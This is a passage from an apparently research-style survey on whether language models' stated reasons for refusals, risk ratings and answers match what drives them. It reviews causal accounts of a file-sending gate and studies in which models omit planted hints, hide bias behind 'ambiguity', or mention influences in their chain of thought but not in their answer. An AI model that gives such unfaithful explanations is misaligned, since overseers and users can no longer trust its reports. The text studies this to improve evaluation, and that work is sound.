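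Halpern gives an example with the same structure, a fire in which a dropped match counts only if there was no lightning. He notes that all versions of his and Pearl's definition agree on it. Part (b) of the 2005 definition excludes the outside recipient. The recipient matters only if we lift the suspension, but part (b) also lets us return R to its actual value, and then the gate allows the request even though the recipient is an outsider. In *Beyond But-for Test*, Liu, Shao and Liao (2026) also hold a step at its actual value to explain why one argument in a debate survives attacks by others.

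The NESS test gives the right answer only if "sufficient" means more than guaranteeing the outcome. Wright and Puppe imagine someone who drinks a poison with no antidote and is beheaded before it takes effect. Given the laws of nature, the poison guaranteed death within hours, but the process by which it kills was never completed. They therefore count it as lawfully sufficient but not causally sufficient. Similarly, D, C and the missing approval guarantee a denial under the gate's rules, although the check that would have used them never ran.

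*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* objects that the NESS test relies on the word "sufficient" without defining it, and that a proper definition would probably need structural equations like Halpern and Pearl's. In his 2008 paper, Halpern built a definition along these lines and gave conditions under which it agrees with theirs. Here is how the accounts treat the denial of Request 1 by the two gates:

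| Account | Both checks always run | The gate stops after finding the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reasons | {S}; {D, C, not U} | the same |
| But-for test | no cause | no cause |
| NESS test, guaranteeing the outcome is enough | S; D; C; not U | the same |
| NESS test, the process must be complete | S; D; C; not U | S |
| 2005 definition | S; D; C; not U | S |
| 2015 definition | {S, D}; {S, C}; {S, U} | S |
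| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 for each fact | 1 or 1/2 for S, 0 for the others |

The last entry is uncertain because we derived it from a strange hypothetical situation. We held R at false, although the second check should have found a reason to deny with the suspension lifted and the other facts unchanged. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same difficulty with Billy's rock, which would have to miss although his aim was perfect. If we permit this situation, the suspension has a responsibility of 1. Otherwise, we have to change the recipient, the file or the approval before the suspension becomes decisive, so its responsibility is 1/2.

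The verdicts also depend on which steps the model includes. Without R, the equations for the two gates are identical, and the 2015 definition returns the three pairs for both. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* concludes more generally that showing one thing caused an outcome and preempted another requires a variable that would have had a different value if the other had been the cause. Lawyers use such a variable when they show that the fatal bullet entered from the left, where only one of the two gunmen was standing. For a gate, the equivalent evidence is a log of which checks ran. An organization that records only the facts of each request and the decision cannot later establish which rule was responsible.

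Adding variables to the model can change which facts count as causes, even for the original gate, where both checks always run. Suppose the gate's log distinguishes denials for suspension alone, for the file alone and for both. If we include these three categories as steps in the model, we can hold the first two at their actual value, false. Changing any one of the four facts then makes "both" false as well, and the gate allows the request. Each fact is now a cause by itself under the 2015 definition. Halpern defends this result for the similar case of a fire, arguing that if we include the mechanism in the model, we presumably care which mechanism produced the outcome. Halpern and Pearl regard it as a strength that people who disagree about a cause must argue about which model is better. That argument is manageable for a gate, because anyone with the code can see its steps, but much harder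 for a neural network, whose calculations are not divided into checks.

### Dependence and process

The central objection to using sufficient reasons as a standard is that systems that always make the same decisions have the same sufficient reasons, however differently they work. The two gates illustrate this. Suppose the assistant explains the denial of Request 1 by saying that the user had not approved sending a confidential file outside the company. That is a complete sufficient reason for either gate's denial, so the explanation's causal recall is 1. But with the second gate, the explanation describes a check that never ran. The same can happen with Arunkumar V's GlassGate, where the first matching rule decides.

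For the person who was refused, what the decision depends on may matter more than how the gate reached it. The second gate denied Request 1 only because of the suspension, but a user who fixes only the suspension will be denied again by the check that didn't run the first time. The sufficient reasons reveal this second obstacle, but the actual cause does not. Wright and Puppe make a related distinction in law between whether a defendant caused an injury and whether the victim would have suffered it anyway. The second question bears on how much the defendant owes. A refused user mostly needs an answer to a question of this second kind, whether the request would have been denied anyway.

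Auditors often need the first. Suppose a log attributes 1,000 denials to the check on confidential files, but 900 of those requests came from suspended accounts, so the check never ran on them. Every entry gives a true and sufficient reason. An auditor would still conclude that the check had worked 1,000 times, when there is evidence for only 100. If the check has since broken, the log will still look normal as long as most of the denied requests come from suspended accounts.

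Process also matters when a decision-maker has something to hide. Suppose an official rejects every applicant from a certain town without reading further, and rejects other applicants only if their income is too low. An applicant from the town also has a low income, and the rejection letter cites the income. The low income is a sufficient reason for the rejection, although the official never looked at it. Under the but-for test, the official would be cleared, because the applicant's income would have led to rejection anyway. Some judges accept that consequence. Justice Kennedy, dissenting in the 1989 employment case *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins*, wrote that any weaker standard is "a decision to impose liability without causation".

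A full list of sufficient reasons would expose this official, because being from the town is one of them. It would not expose a second official who applies the income rule correctly to everyone but chose it because it keeps out people from the town. The second official makes the same decisions as an honest one, so changing the facts about an applicant would not distinguish them. Investigators would need other evidence, such as emails about how the official chose the rule.

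Wright proposes a test of the decision process, under which a piece of information contributed to a decision if the person considered it and it counted in favor of what they decided. Under this test, the income did not contribute to the first official's decision, and the missing approval did not contribute to the second gate's. We can apply the test to a gate by reading the log, but applying it to a language model requires evidence from the model's internal workings or from the reasoning it writes before answering, if that reasoning is reliable.

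The objection also has more force against language models because an evaluator can try only some of the possible requests. If two gates agree on every possible request, the difference between them can never affect anyone's request. But suppose two models refuse the same 500 test questions, one because it reacts to violent words and the other because it recognizes dangerous plans. They are likely to disagree on a harmless question about killing weeds, so a user who asks it has good reason to care which process the model uses.

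### Causes and reasons

Graff (2025) argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that explanations of this kind do not give a system's reasons. He is replying to Zerilli and to Baum and colleagues, who hold that explainable AI can show a model's reasons for its classifications. The dispute is about motivating reasons, the considerations for which someone acts.

Graff considers two families of views about motivating reasons. On the first, a motivating reason is a state that causes or disposes someone to act. Opaque models have internal states that cause their outputs. But a person who acts for a reason also takes it to count in favor of the action, and Graff finds it unclear how an opaque model's states could amount to such an attitude.

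On the second family of views, a reason explanation makes sense of a decision by showing what was good about it from the decision-maker's perspective. Whoever gives the explanation should be able to answer further questions about why the decision-maker thought that mattered. This works only for a decision-maker with recognizable beliefs and concerns, which Graff argues opaque models lack. He concludes that "causal explanation" better describes what these methods provide, and that talk of reasons may lead users to expect too much and rely on the systems too heavily.

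The argument doesn't undermine the definition of a sufficient reason, which attributes no motives to the gate. If a user asks why it should matter that the recipient is outside the company, only the people who wrote the rule can answer. But Graff's preferred label doesn't fit perfectly either. For the gate that stops early, {D, C, not U} is a sufficient reason for the denial but no part of its cause. A sufficient reason describes what the decision depends on, which can differ from both its cause and anyone's motive for it.

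Graff's second argument is harder to apply to a chatbot because a chatbot, unlike a filter that returns only "blocked", will answer the further questions. Asked why it declined to discuss a poison, it can say that someone might get hurt and that it wants to avoid this. However, Graff requires the answers to be accurate, and a fluent answer about what the model values is another self-explanation that may be unfaithful. An evaluator can test "I declined because your message asks for the dose that would kill an adult" by varying the request, since the explanation cites a fact about it. The guarantee test cannot be applied to a motive, such as "I declined because I care about your safety", until someone specifies which requests a model with that motive would refuse.

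## Whether stated reasons for refusals match what drives them

When a language model declines a harmful request, it usually gives a moral reason. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, which declined 77% of the time. In 70% of these refusals, the model called the request harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong. In 23% it gave no reason, in 6% it cited its own rules or guidelines, and in 1% it claimed it couldn't do what the user asked. Another model, GPT-5.5, sorted the replies into these groups, and its labels matched those of human coders on 72 of the 77 refusals they checked.

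The models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a moral reason in 92% of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Two Llama 3.1 models also usually gave none. In a further 2% of cases, a safety filter blocked the prompt and the user got only an error message, which Li and colleagues call "in some ways a maximally bare refusal".

When a model refuses without giving a reason, an evaluator has no explanation to test, even though the refusal may well have a sufficient reason. A developer could therefore eliminate unfaithful explanations by training a model to give none, and a score that penalized only false reasons would reward this. Any such score should be reported with the share of refusals that include a reason. Citing guidelines is hardly better than giving no reason, because "my guidelines don't allow this" fits nearly every refusal and doesn't identify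 what in the request the guidelines forbid.

A moral reason describes the request, though often very broadly. Every prompt in this study was harmful, so "this request is harmful" was probably true of all of them, unlike the similar reason a model gave for refusing the question about killing a Python process. But that reason doesn't always guarantee a refusal. Suppose we use the 200 prompts as the alternative requests and set the threshold at 0.9. Llama-3.1-8B complied at least partly with 8% of the prompts, so for that model "harmful" just passes the guarantee test. Qwen3-32B, when it reasoned before answering, complied with 38%, so the same reason fails. Narrower reasons can be better guarantees of refusal. On average, the 16 models declined 95% of prompts about violent crime but only 47% of those asking for specialized advice.

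Li and colleagues studied the wording of refusals but did not test whether the stated reasons were the real ones. Some evidence suggests that the wording is a poor guide. Besides the model that refused the balloon question, Kim and Kim trained a second copy on the same explanations without the stock refusal. They then compared which words in 74 harmless requests most affected how each copy began its reply. These were risky-sounding words in 40 requests for the first copy and in only one for the second, so the copies reacted to different parts of a request even though they had learned the same reasons.

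### Risk ratings and the reasons given for them

*Necessary or Sufficient?* tests the reasons that models give for their safety judgments, which are risk ratings from 1 (benign) to 5 (critical) rather than refusals. Each of 100 artificial prompts combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, each from a different category. The eight categories included personal information, profanity, requests for illegal advice and jailbreak attempts, which try to get a model to ignore its safeguards. A model rated each prompt and named three categories, in order, as the strongest influences on its rating.

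Because the researchers had stored the passages separately, they could remove any of them cleanly. They gave each category in a prompt two scores:

- For necessity, they deleted its passage, left everything else in place and asked for a new rating three times. The score is the share of ratings that differed from the original, even by one point.
- For sufficiency, they kept its passage and the ordinary request, deleted the other risky passages and again asked three times. The score is the share of ratings that matched the original.

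They then compared these scores with the order in which the model had named the categories, using a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. The average was 0.431 for necessity and 0.580 for sufficiency. Individual results ranged from 0.014 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on necessity to 0.755 for Gemini 3.5 Flash on sufficiency. Four of the eight models in these averages are GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort.

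In 25.8% of cases, a category the model had not named scored higher on necessity than the weakest one it had named. For sufficiency the figure was 8.9%, but this is limited evidence that models named the right categories. A prompt had at most four risky passages and the model named three categories, so there was little left to omit. The category that models named third also had an average sufficiency of 0.042, so its passage alone almost never reproduced the rating, and if most passages score close to zero, few omissions can count as serious.

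The models named jailbreak attempts more often than any other category, relative to how often each appeared. Yet by both measures, harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the ratings more. Arunkumar V's models also seemed to favor alarming reasons when explaining a gate's denials.

More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which categories to name. Without reasoning, it left out a category with higher sufficiency in 25% of prompts, and this share fell to 12%, 9% and 3% as reasoning effort rose. The correlation between the order in which it named categories and their sufficiency rose from 0.524 without reasoning to 0.637 at medium effort, then fell to 0.480 at high effort.

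The same models did worse when they matched clients with financial advisors. The correlations were 0.349 for necessity and 0.354 for sufficiency. On either measure, a fact the model hadn't named scored higher than the weakest one it had named in about 58% of cases. Each client profile had 18 facts, so the models had many more to overlook. Ordinary chatbot requests also contain many factors, so the results for prompts with three or four neatly separated risks may be too optimistic.

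Both scores measure one factor at a time, so they miss factors that matter only in combination. The table shows this by applying both scores to the file-sending gate's denials. "Deleting" a fact here means replacing it with the harmless alternative, such as an account in good standing.

| Fact | Request 1: necessity | Request 1: sufficiency | Request 2: necessity | Request 2: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
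| S: suspended | 0 | 1 | not present | not present |
| D: outside recipient | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: confidential | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Not U: no approval | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The recipient, the file and the missing approval are together a sufficient reason for denying Request 1, yet each scores zero on both measures. A risk rating could depend on a combination in the same way, for example if a jailbreak attempt affected the rating only when it accompanied a harmful request.

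An evaluator could test the stated reason as a whole by keeping all the named passages and deleting the rest. The researchers had in effect already done this for prompts with four risky passages, since deleting the only unnamed passage leaves the three named ones. The strongest unnamed passage had an average necessity of 0.365, so the named passages alone preserved the rating only about 63% of the time. This estimate is rough because a model could also name a category that wasn't in the prompt. The test is also demanding because a change from 5 to 4 counts as a failure even if a company would block both prompts. The stated reasons might explain a decision to block better than they explain an exact rating.

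### Deleting the words a guardrail cites

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, built ARBITER, a safety classifier, or guardrail, that explains its decisions. It first writes a short argument that the prompt is safe and another that it is unsafe, then compares them and gives a label. If the label is "unsafe", it also lists the words or phrases that made the prompt unsafe, which it must copy exactly so that anyone can check that they appear in the prompt.

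To find out whether ARBITER depended on these phrases, Islam and colleagues deleted them and ran it again. They trained three versions, each on a different dataset, and tested each on all three datasets, which gave nine combinations. Before any deletion, ARBITER gave the "unsafe" label an average probability of 0.99. Deleting every cited phrase lowered this by between 0.439 and 0.808, depending on the combination. They also tried deleting only the first phrase, the first two, or the first three. Averaged over all these deletions and all nine combinations, the probability fell by 0.531.

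The cited phrases clearly mattered, but the result is hard to interpret beyond that. In the combination with the smallest drop, the average probability was still 0.56 after all the cited phrases were deleted. ARBITER may have left out something it relied on, or it may have given one complete reason for a prompt that had two, and the deletion test can't distinguish these cases. Islam and colleagues also report no comparison with deleting the same number of uncited words. A harmful prompt with several words missing may no longer contain a request, so some drop is likely whichever words are deleted.

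The test resembles the reversal test for a contrastive explanation. A test of whether the cited phrases guarantee the outcome would keep those phrases and vary everything else, which is closer to how Nguyen and colleagues' sufficiency score works.

Islam and colleagues included only unsafe prompts that ARBITER had correctly flagged. This leaves out wrongful refusals, where the user probably most needs a faithful explanation. One version of ARBITER flagged only 4.8% of the harmless but alarming prompts in XSTest, but 38% of the safe prompts in another dataset. We don't know whether the phrases it cited in those cases caused the errors.

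When ARBITER labels a prompt safe, its explanation is always the two words "safe prompt", which gives no reason for the permission. Its written comparison of the two arguments could help explain the decision, but two people who read 200 of these comparisons found that about 15% did not match the label that followed.

### Supplying a fact that was missing

Sometimes the stated reason is that something is missing, such as "the user has not approved the send". We can test such a reason by supplying the missing thing. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this for general-knowledge questions, not refusals. Six open models chose from four or six candidate answers, each with a short profile, then named the candidate they had ruled out and what its profile lacked.

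In one case, a model had to decide which of two films had the director who died later. It ruled out a third candidate film because the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence with a date of death to that profile, and the model chose the film. The date was false, but the model's stated reason for ruling out the film was only that the profile gave no date.

Models might also change their answers because any new sentence disturbs them. The experiment therefore had five conditions:

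1. Nothing changes, to check that the model repeats its choice.
2. The rejected candidate's profile gains the missing fact.
3. The rejected candidate's profile gains an irrelevant sentence of about the same length.
4. The profile of a candidate that the model had not mentioned gains the missing fact.
5. That other profile gains the irrelevant sentence.

The table compares these conditions in pairs. In each cell, the first number is how many questions had the model switch to the edited candidate only under the first edit, and the second is how many had it switch only under the second edit. Results in bold remained statistically significant after Rastogi corrected for twelve comparisons.

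| Comparison | Three models, four candidates | Three other models, four candidates | First three models, six candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, both in the rejected profile | **25 / 7** | 10 / 6 | 32 / 15 |
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, both in the unmentioned profile | 17 / 6 | 13 / 4 | **22 / 5** |
| Missing fact in the rejected or the unmentioned profile | 34 / 18 | 15 / 18 | **51 / 25** |
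| Irrelevant sentence in the rejected or the unmentioned profile | 19 / 9 | 11 / 9 | **36 / 9** |

Adding the missing fact changed more choices than adding the irrelevant sentence in all six comparisons in the first two rows, but only two of these differences were significant, and one of them depended on a single model. The effect was also small, with 25 switches in about 380 questions in the top left cell. Rastogi adds that the sentences with the missing fact read more naturally in context than the irrelevant ones, which may explain part of the difference.

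The clearest result, in the last row, is that an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when it was added to the rejected candidate's profile than when it was added to the other one. The candidate a model explicitly rejects is probably its second choice, so a small change may be enough to alter the decision. Anyone who supplies a missing fact and sees the decision change should therefore check whether an irrelevant addition in the same place would have changed it too.

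In about 32% of the specific complaints, the supposedly missing fact was already in the profile. An evaluator can reject such a reason by reading the profile, without running the model again.

Rastogi also found an error in the program that read the models' choices. Some replies named the chosen candidate and then discussed the rejected one, and the program recorded the rejected candidate as the choice. This happened in 17.1% of the replies where he could check it. Without the correction, six of the twelve comparisons would have appeared significant instead of four.

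Like any single change, supplying a missing fact may not reverse a refusal that has several sufficient reasons, even when the stated reason was true. The test is therefore better at showing that a missing fact mattered than at showing that it didn't.

### Predicting refusals and reversals

If models understand what drives their refusals, they should be able to predict them. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then sent the same requests in fresh conversations, and repeated this with two paraphrases of each request. The models' accuracy ranged from 80.0% (Llama 3.1 405B) to 95.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5). For requests that a model refused in some wordings and answered in others, accuracy fell to 56–79%.

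The high overall accuracy is partly due to easy cases. Two thirds of the requests ranged from clearly safe to borderline, and the models answered even the borderline ones almost every time. The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%.

A model could also predict its refusals accurately from how dangerous requests sound, without identifying which words or facts led to each refusal. It would need to identify them to describe a change to the request that would reverse its decision.

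In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for such changes. The models made simple yes/no predictions, such as whether a person had heart disease, given their age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. Each of the three tasks had fewer than 2,000 possible cases, so the researchers ran every model on all of them and knew exactly which changes would reverse each prediction and which of those was smallest.

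When asked for any change that would reverse the prediction, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. On average, only 2.9% of their answers were the smallest possible change. When OpenAI's o3 was asked what would make it predict a price above $1.5 million for a house, it described the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models tended to suggest changes that were too small. On a task about people's income, the share of changes that reversed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest change 14.9% of the time.

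Inconsistent decisions don't explain these failures. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income task in 50 ways for one model, and 91.4% of the changes that had failed under the original wording also failed under every rewording. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

In this study, "smallest" refers to how far the values move, not how many facts change. The minimality test for a contrastive explanation instead depends only on whether some of the facts could have stayed as they were. The answer about the largest house would often fail that test too, since extra floors and bathrooms may not be needed if the house is big enough.

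This experiment comes closest of those in this section to allowing a full test of sufficient reasons. It uses a short list of factors, covers every combination of their values and, for all the models except o3, uses a setting that removes most of the randomness. A program could compute every sufficient reason for each prediction from the complete table, just as for a gate. But Mayne and colleagues asked the models only for changes, so they had no stated reasons to compare with the computed ones.

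We can't build complete tables for ordinary text, but we can still check whether a proposed edit changes the model's answer. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten open models judge whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. Each model then tried to change its own answer by editing the text as little as possible. Larger models did much better. On film reviews, 4% of the edits by the smallest Llama model worked, compared with 89% for the largest.

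Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. But their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, while the smallest here had about one billion. The tasks differ too. A model can reverse a verdict on a film review by replacing "dull" with "engaging", whereas the tables required it to know exactly where its prediction would change.

In one version of the experiment, the models first listed the words they identified as causing their answer and then changed only those words. These edits more closely matched the words that people had marked as evidence, but they did not consistently work better. For film reviews, the largest Qwen model's edits worked 94% of the time with the plain instruction and 83% when it listed its reasons first. An evaluator who scored explanations by their agreement with human judgment would have preferred the edits that worked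 less often.

Successful edits are not strong evidence of a faithful explanation either. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" would change almost anyone's verdict on a review, whatever the model originally relied on. Kalyvas and colleagues show that large models can make edits that lead to the opposite answer, but they did not test whether the edited words were sufficient for the original answer.

### When the refusal depends on the model's reasoning

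Every test so far looks for the reason in the request. When a model reasons before it answers, the refusal can also depend on what it happens to write in its chain of thought. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied this in four open models with 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and some borderline. For each prompt, a model wrote five separate chains of thought, then five answers from each chain. An automatic evaluator scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

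They compared how much the scores varied across all 25 answers to a prompt with how much they varied among the five answers that shared a chain of thought. Suppose a model writes two chains of thought for the same prompt, and one always leads to refusal and the other to compliance. The standard deviation is then 0.5 across all the answers but zero within each chain.

In all four models, the scores varied less on average once the chain of thought was fixed. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a chain was 0.003, so the written reasoning almost completely determined whether the model would refuse. Small groups of answers tend to show slightly less variation by chance. If a model refused at random half the time, the expected standard deviation would be about 0.49 for 25 answers and 0.43 for five. That difference is too small to explain the drops from about 0.5 to nearly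 zero that Yamaguchi and colleagues saw for some prompts.

For those prompts, the request alone doesn't determine whether the model refuses. An explanation of a refusal that cites only the request therefore leaves out something that affected the outcome.

An evaluator could add the chain of thought to the list of factors, but this can make the test trivial. A chain that ends with "so I must decline" nearly guarantees a refusal, whatever considerations came before it. The experiment shows that the written reasoning influences whether a model refuses, but not that the reasons written there led to the refusal.

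## Whether written reasoning reveals what drove the answer

A model's written reasoning can influence whether it refuses, as Yamaguchi and colleagues found, so it is tempting to treat the chain of thought as the explanation. But a model can write a coherent argument for an answer without mentioning the fact that led it to that answer. Researchers look for such omissions by planting a hint:

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
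2. They ask again with an added cue that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B.
3. They keep the cases where the model switches to the answer in the cue.
4. They check whether the chain of thought mentions the cue.

The two prompts differ only in the cue, so the researchers know at least one thing that drove the second answer, which they rarely know with ordinary text.

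Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. Cues such as a supposed expert's opinion changed models' answers, but the models' reasoning didn't mention them. The same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. How much the answer depended on the written steps varied greatly from task to task. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two models that reason at length before answering. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

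### Twelve open-weight models

Young (2026) points out that these studies covered at most four models each. *Lie to Me* repeated the experiment with 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. The 498 questions came from MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. The hints were a professor's opinion, a claimed earlier answer, a visual pattern, a tag in the question's metadata, information about the grading, and material from a leaked or stolen source. Models acknowledged the hints that had influenced them at rates from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale).

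A second study of the same data, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compared the chain of thought with the answer the user sees by searching each for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

| Where the hint's keywords appeared | Share of 10,506 cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

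In 67% of cases, the answer did not mention the hint. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers mentioned it, although 93% of its chains of thought did. In 92.5% of cases, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the most forthcoming model in the first study, mentioned the hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer, so users who saw only its answers would have had a very different impression of its honesty.

Both the chain of thought and the final answer mentioned the professor in 58.8% of the cases with that hint, the highest rate for any hint. When models followed an earlier answer or used leaked material, usually only the chain of thought mentioned it. Young suggests that training is responsible, though he did not test this. If developers reward a model only for its final answer, it may learn to leave out anything suspicious from that answer while still using it in its reasoning.

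The 11.8% figure probably underestimates silent influence, because a keyword is weak evidence of an acknowledgment. A model can mention the professor and then claim to have worked out the answer independently. For the professor hint, 97.5% of the chains of thought contained a keyword, but Claude Sonnet 4, the judge in the first study, rated only 53.9% faithful. Other keywords, such as "consistent", "source" and "sequence", are common in scientific reasoning that has nothing to do with a hint. The choice of classifier also matters a great deal, since Young found that agreement between classifiers on the professor hint was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

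Another problem works in the opposite direction. The second study counts a case if the answer matches the hint's target instead of the correct answer, even if the model would have given the same answer without the hint. Suppose a model would get 30% of the questions wrong anyway, and each hint points to one of the three wrong options at random. About 10% of its answers would then match the hint by coincidence. The actual share across all runs with a hint was about 29%, so under these assumptions up to a third of the cases could involve no influence at all, and the model would have had nothing to acknowledge. Random variation between runs can have a similar effect. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a filter to reduce the effect of cases dominated by noise when they released OpenAI's tests of this general kind in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

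### A necessary factor left out

If removing the hint from a question changes the model's answer, the hint was necessary for that answer. An explanation that omits the hint therefore can't give a sufficient reason, however good its argument is. The same question without the hint is a counterexample, because every fact the explanation cites still holds but the model answers differently.

This argument assumes that the model answers consistently. Under a probabilistic standard, one counterexample isn't enough to reject an explanation, and the result depends on how many of the alternative prompts contain the hint. Few prompts outside an experiment do, so an explanation that omits the hint would usually fail this standard too.

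An explanation that mentions the hint can also fall short of a sufficient reason. Young's models gave the hinted answer in only 29% of the runs with a hint, so "a professor suggested B" is far from guaranteeing B. A sufficient reason would also have to include whatever made the model follow the hint on that question, such as signs that it didn't know the subject. Researchers who plant hints check the explanation for one necessary factor and don't test the rest of it.

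They also can't detect the influence of a hint that points to the answer the model would have given anyway. In this form of preemption, the model might stop working on the question as soon as it sees the professor's opinion, but comparing its answers with and without the hint would show no difference.

None of these questions was likely to provoke a refusal. To adapt the experiment, a researcher could take requests that a model normally answers, add a cue such as a note that the user's account is under review, and check whether the model's explanation mentions the note in cases where it now refuses. Until someone does this, we can't use Young's 11.8% to estimate how often explanations of refusals leave out something important. Models might mention an account review more readily than a leaked answer key, because it sounds like a respectable reason. But many refusals depend on something nobody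 planted, such as an alarming word, which a model may be less able to identify than a sentence about a professor.

The method is also becoming less useful for the strongest models, because it can only score cases where a model follows the hint, and these models no longer do. According to Mayne, Kang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 began to ignore such hints reliably, and Anthropic stopped using the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

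### Predicting the next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues therefore devised a test that needs no hint. Their paper, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. The model answers a yes/no question about, say, a patient's risk of heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then sees another patient who differs in one or two facts and predicts how the first model will answer. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. If a₀ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and a₁ its accuracy with them, the score is

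(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

The score is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanations remove. If they raise its accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, the score is 0.1/0.3, or about 33%.

The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets and averaged the results over five predictors. Explanations helped the predictors for all 18 models, and the earlier scores of 11% to 37% correspond to accuracy gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The conclusion was the same when the predictors read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for users. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family had higher scores, but the proprietary models showed no such trend.

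The explanations might have helped only because any sensible account of a case makes prediction easier. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. Scores averaged 30% to 36% with a model's own explanations and 28% to 33% with the substitutes. The researchers take the difference of 1.7 to 4.3 points as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But roughly nine tenths of the benefit remained when another model wrote the explanation, so most of it may come from reasoning the models share. An explanation can help in this way without revealing anything specific to the model that made the decision.

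Between 5% and 15% of explanations were classed as egregiously misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after seeing them. In one moral dilemma, four men would die if the model did nothing, and four women would die if it acted. GPT-5.2 chose to do nothing, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to act, although the numbers were still equal and the principle still applied. The facts it had cited were therefore not sufficient for its first choice. Its explanation left out the victims' sex, a necessary factor that nobody had planted in this case. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved the same way.

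Explanations were least helpful for these moral dilemmas, with an average score of 6.0%, and most helpful for predicting diabetes, at 42.8%. A refusal is more like a moral dilemma than a diagnosis, so the overall averages may overstate how helpful explanations are for refusals.

Some failures are unavoidable because a model that answers inconsistently can't be fully predictable. The researchers sampled two models repeatedly to calculate the highest score that perfect explanations could achieve, which was 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma-3-27B. Both models scored about 35%, so their explanations could be much better. The test measures only the average case, in a setting where the models had no obvious reason to hide anything. The researchers warn that it may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

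### What matters and what gets mentioned

*Walk the Talk?* edits a question to measure how much each concept in it influences a model's answer. A helper model identifies the concepts, such as the ages of two job candidates, and rewrites the question with one of them removed or changed. The tested model answers each version 50 times. A concept's effect is the divergence between the distributions of the model's answers to the original and rewritten questions. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these effects and how often the model's explanations cite each concept.

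One example comes close to a refusal. A rich man and a low-income man volunteer at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven. Asked "Who is generally incompetent?", GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always chose "Undetermined" rather than either man, and the two GPT models explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the helper model removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help. The question was no less ambiguous, so ambiguity can't have been sufficient for declining to choose. Wealth had by far the largest effect on GPT-4o's answers, but the model's explanations never cited wealth as an influence and always cited the men's tasks, which had almost no effect.

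The researchers suggest that safety training is responsible, since it teaches models to avoid answers that might express prejudice. Avoiding prejudice would be a good reason to decline this question, and GPT-4o could have given it. So models' explanations can omit respectable reasons as well as embarrassing ones, which weakens the hope that they would include a respectable cause of a refusal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still chose "Undetermined" after the edit, so an explanation that cited ambiguity would have passed this test.

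On 30 questions about social bias, the overall scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. These estimates are rough because there were so few questions. GPT-4o's social bias score, for instance, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.86. All three models date from 2024 or earlier.

A model can also score high when its explanations leave out something serious. GPT-3.5 scored highest on the bias questions, but its explanations more often concealed an actual social bias. In the bake-sale question, it was more than twice as likely to pick the person asking for help when that person was rich, and its explanations didn't acknowledge this. GPT-4o's omissions more often concerned the effect of safety training. An auditor would probably care more about GPT-3.5's omissions, but the correlation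 doesn't distinguish between the two kinds.

Prompting did not fix the problem. When the researchers told the models to avoid stereotypes, faithfulness did not improve and sometimes got worse.

### Edits to real prompts

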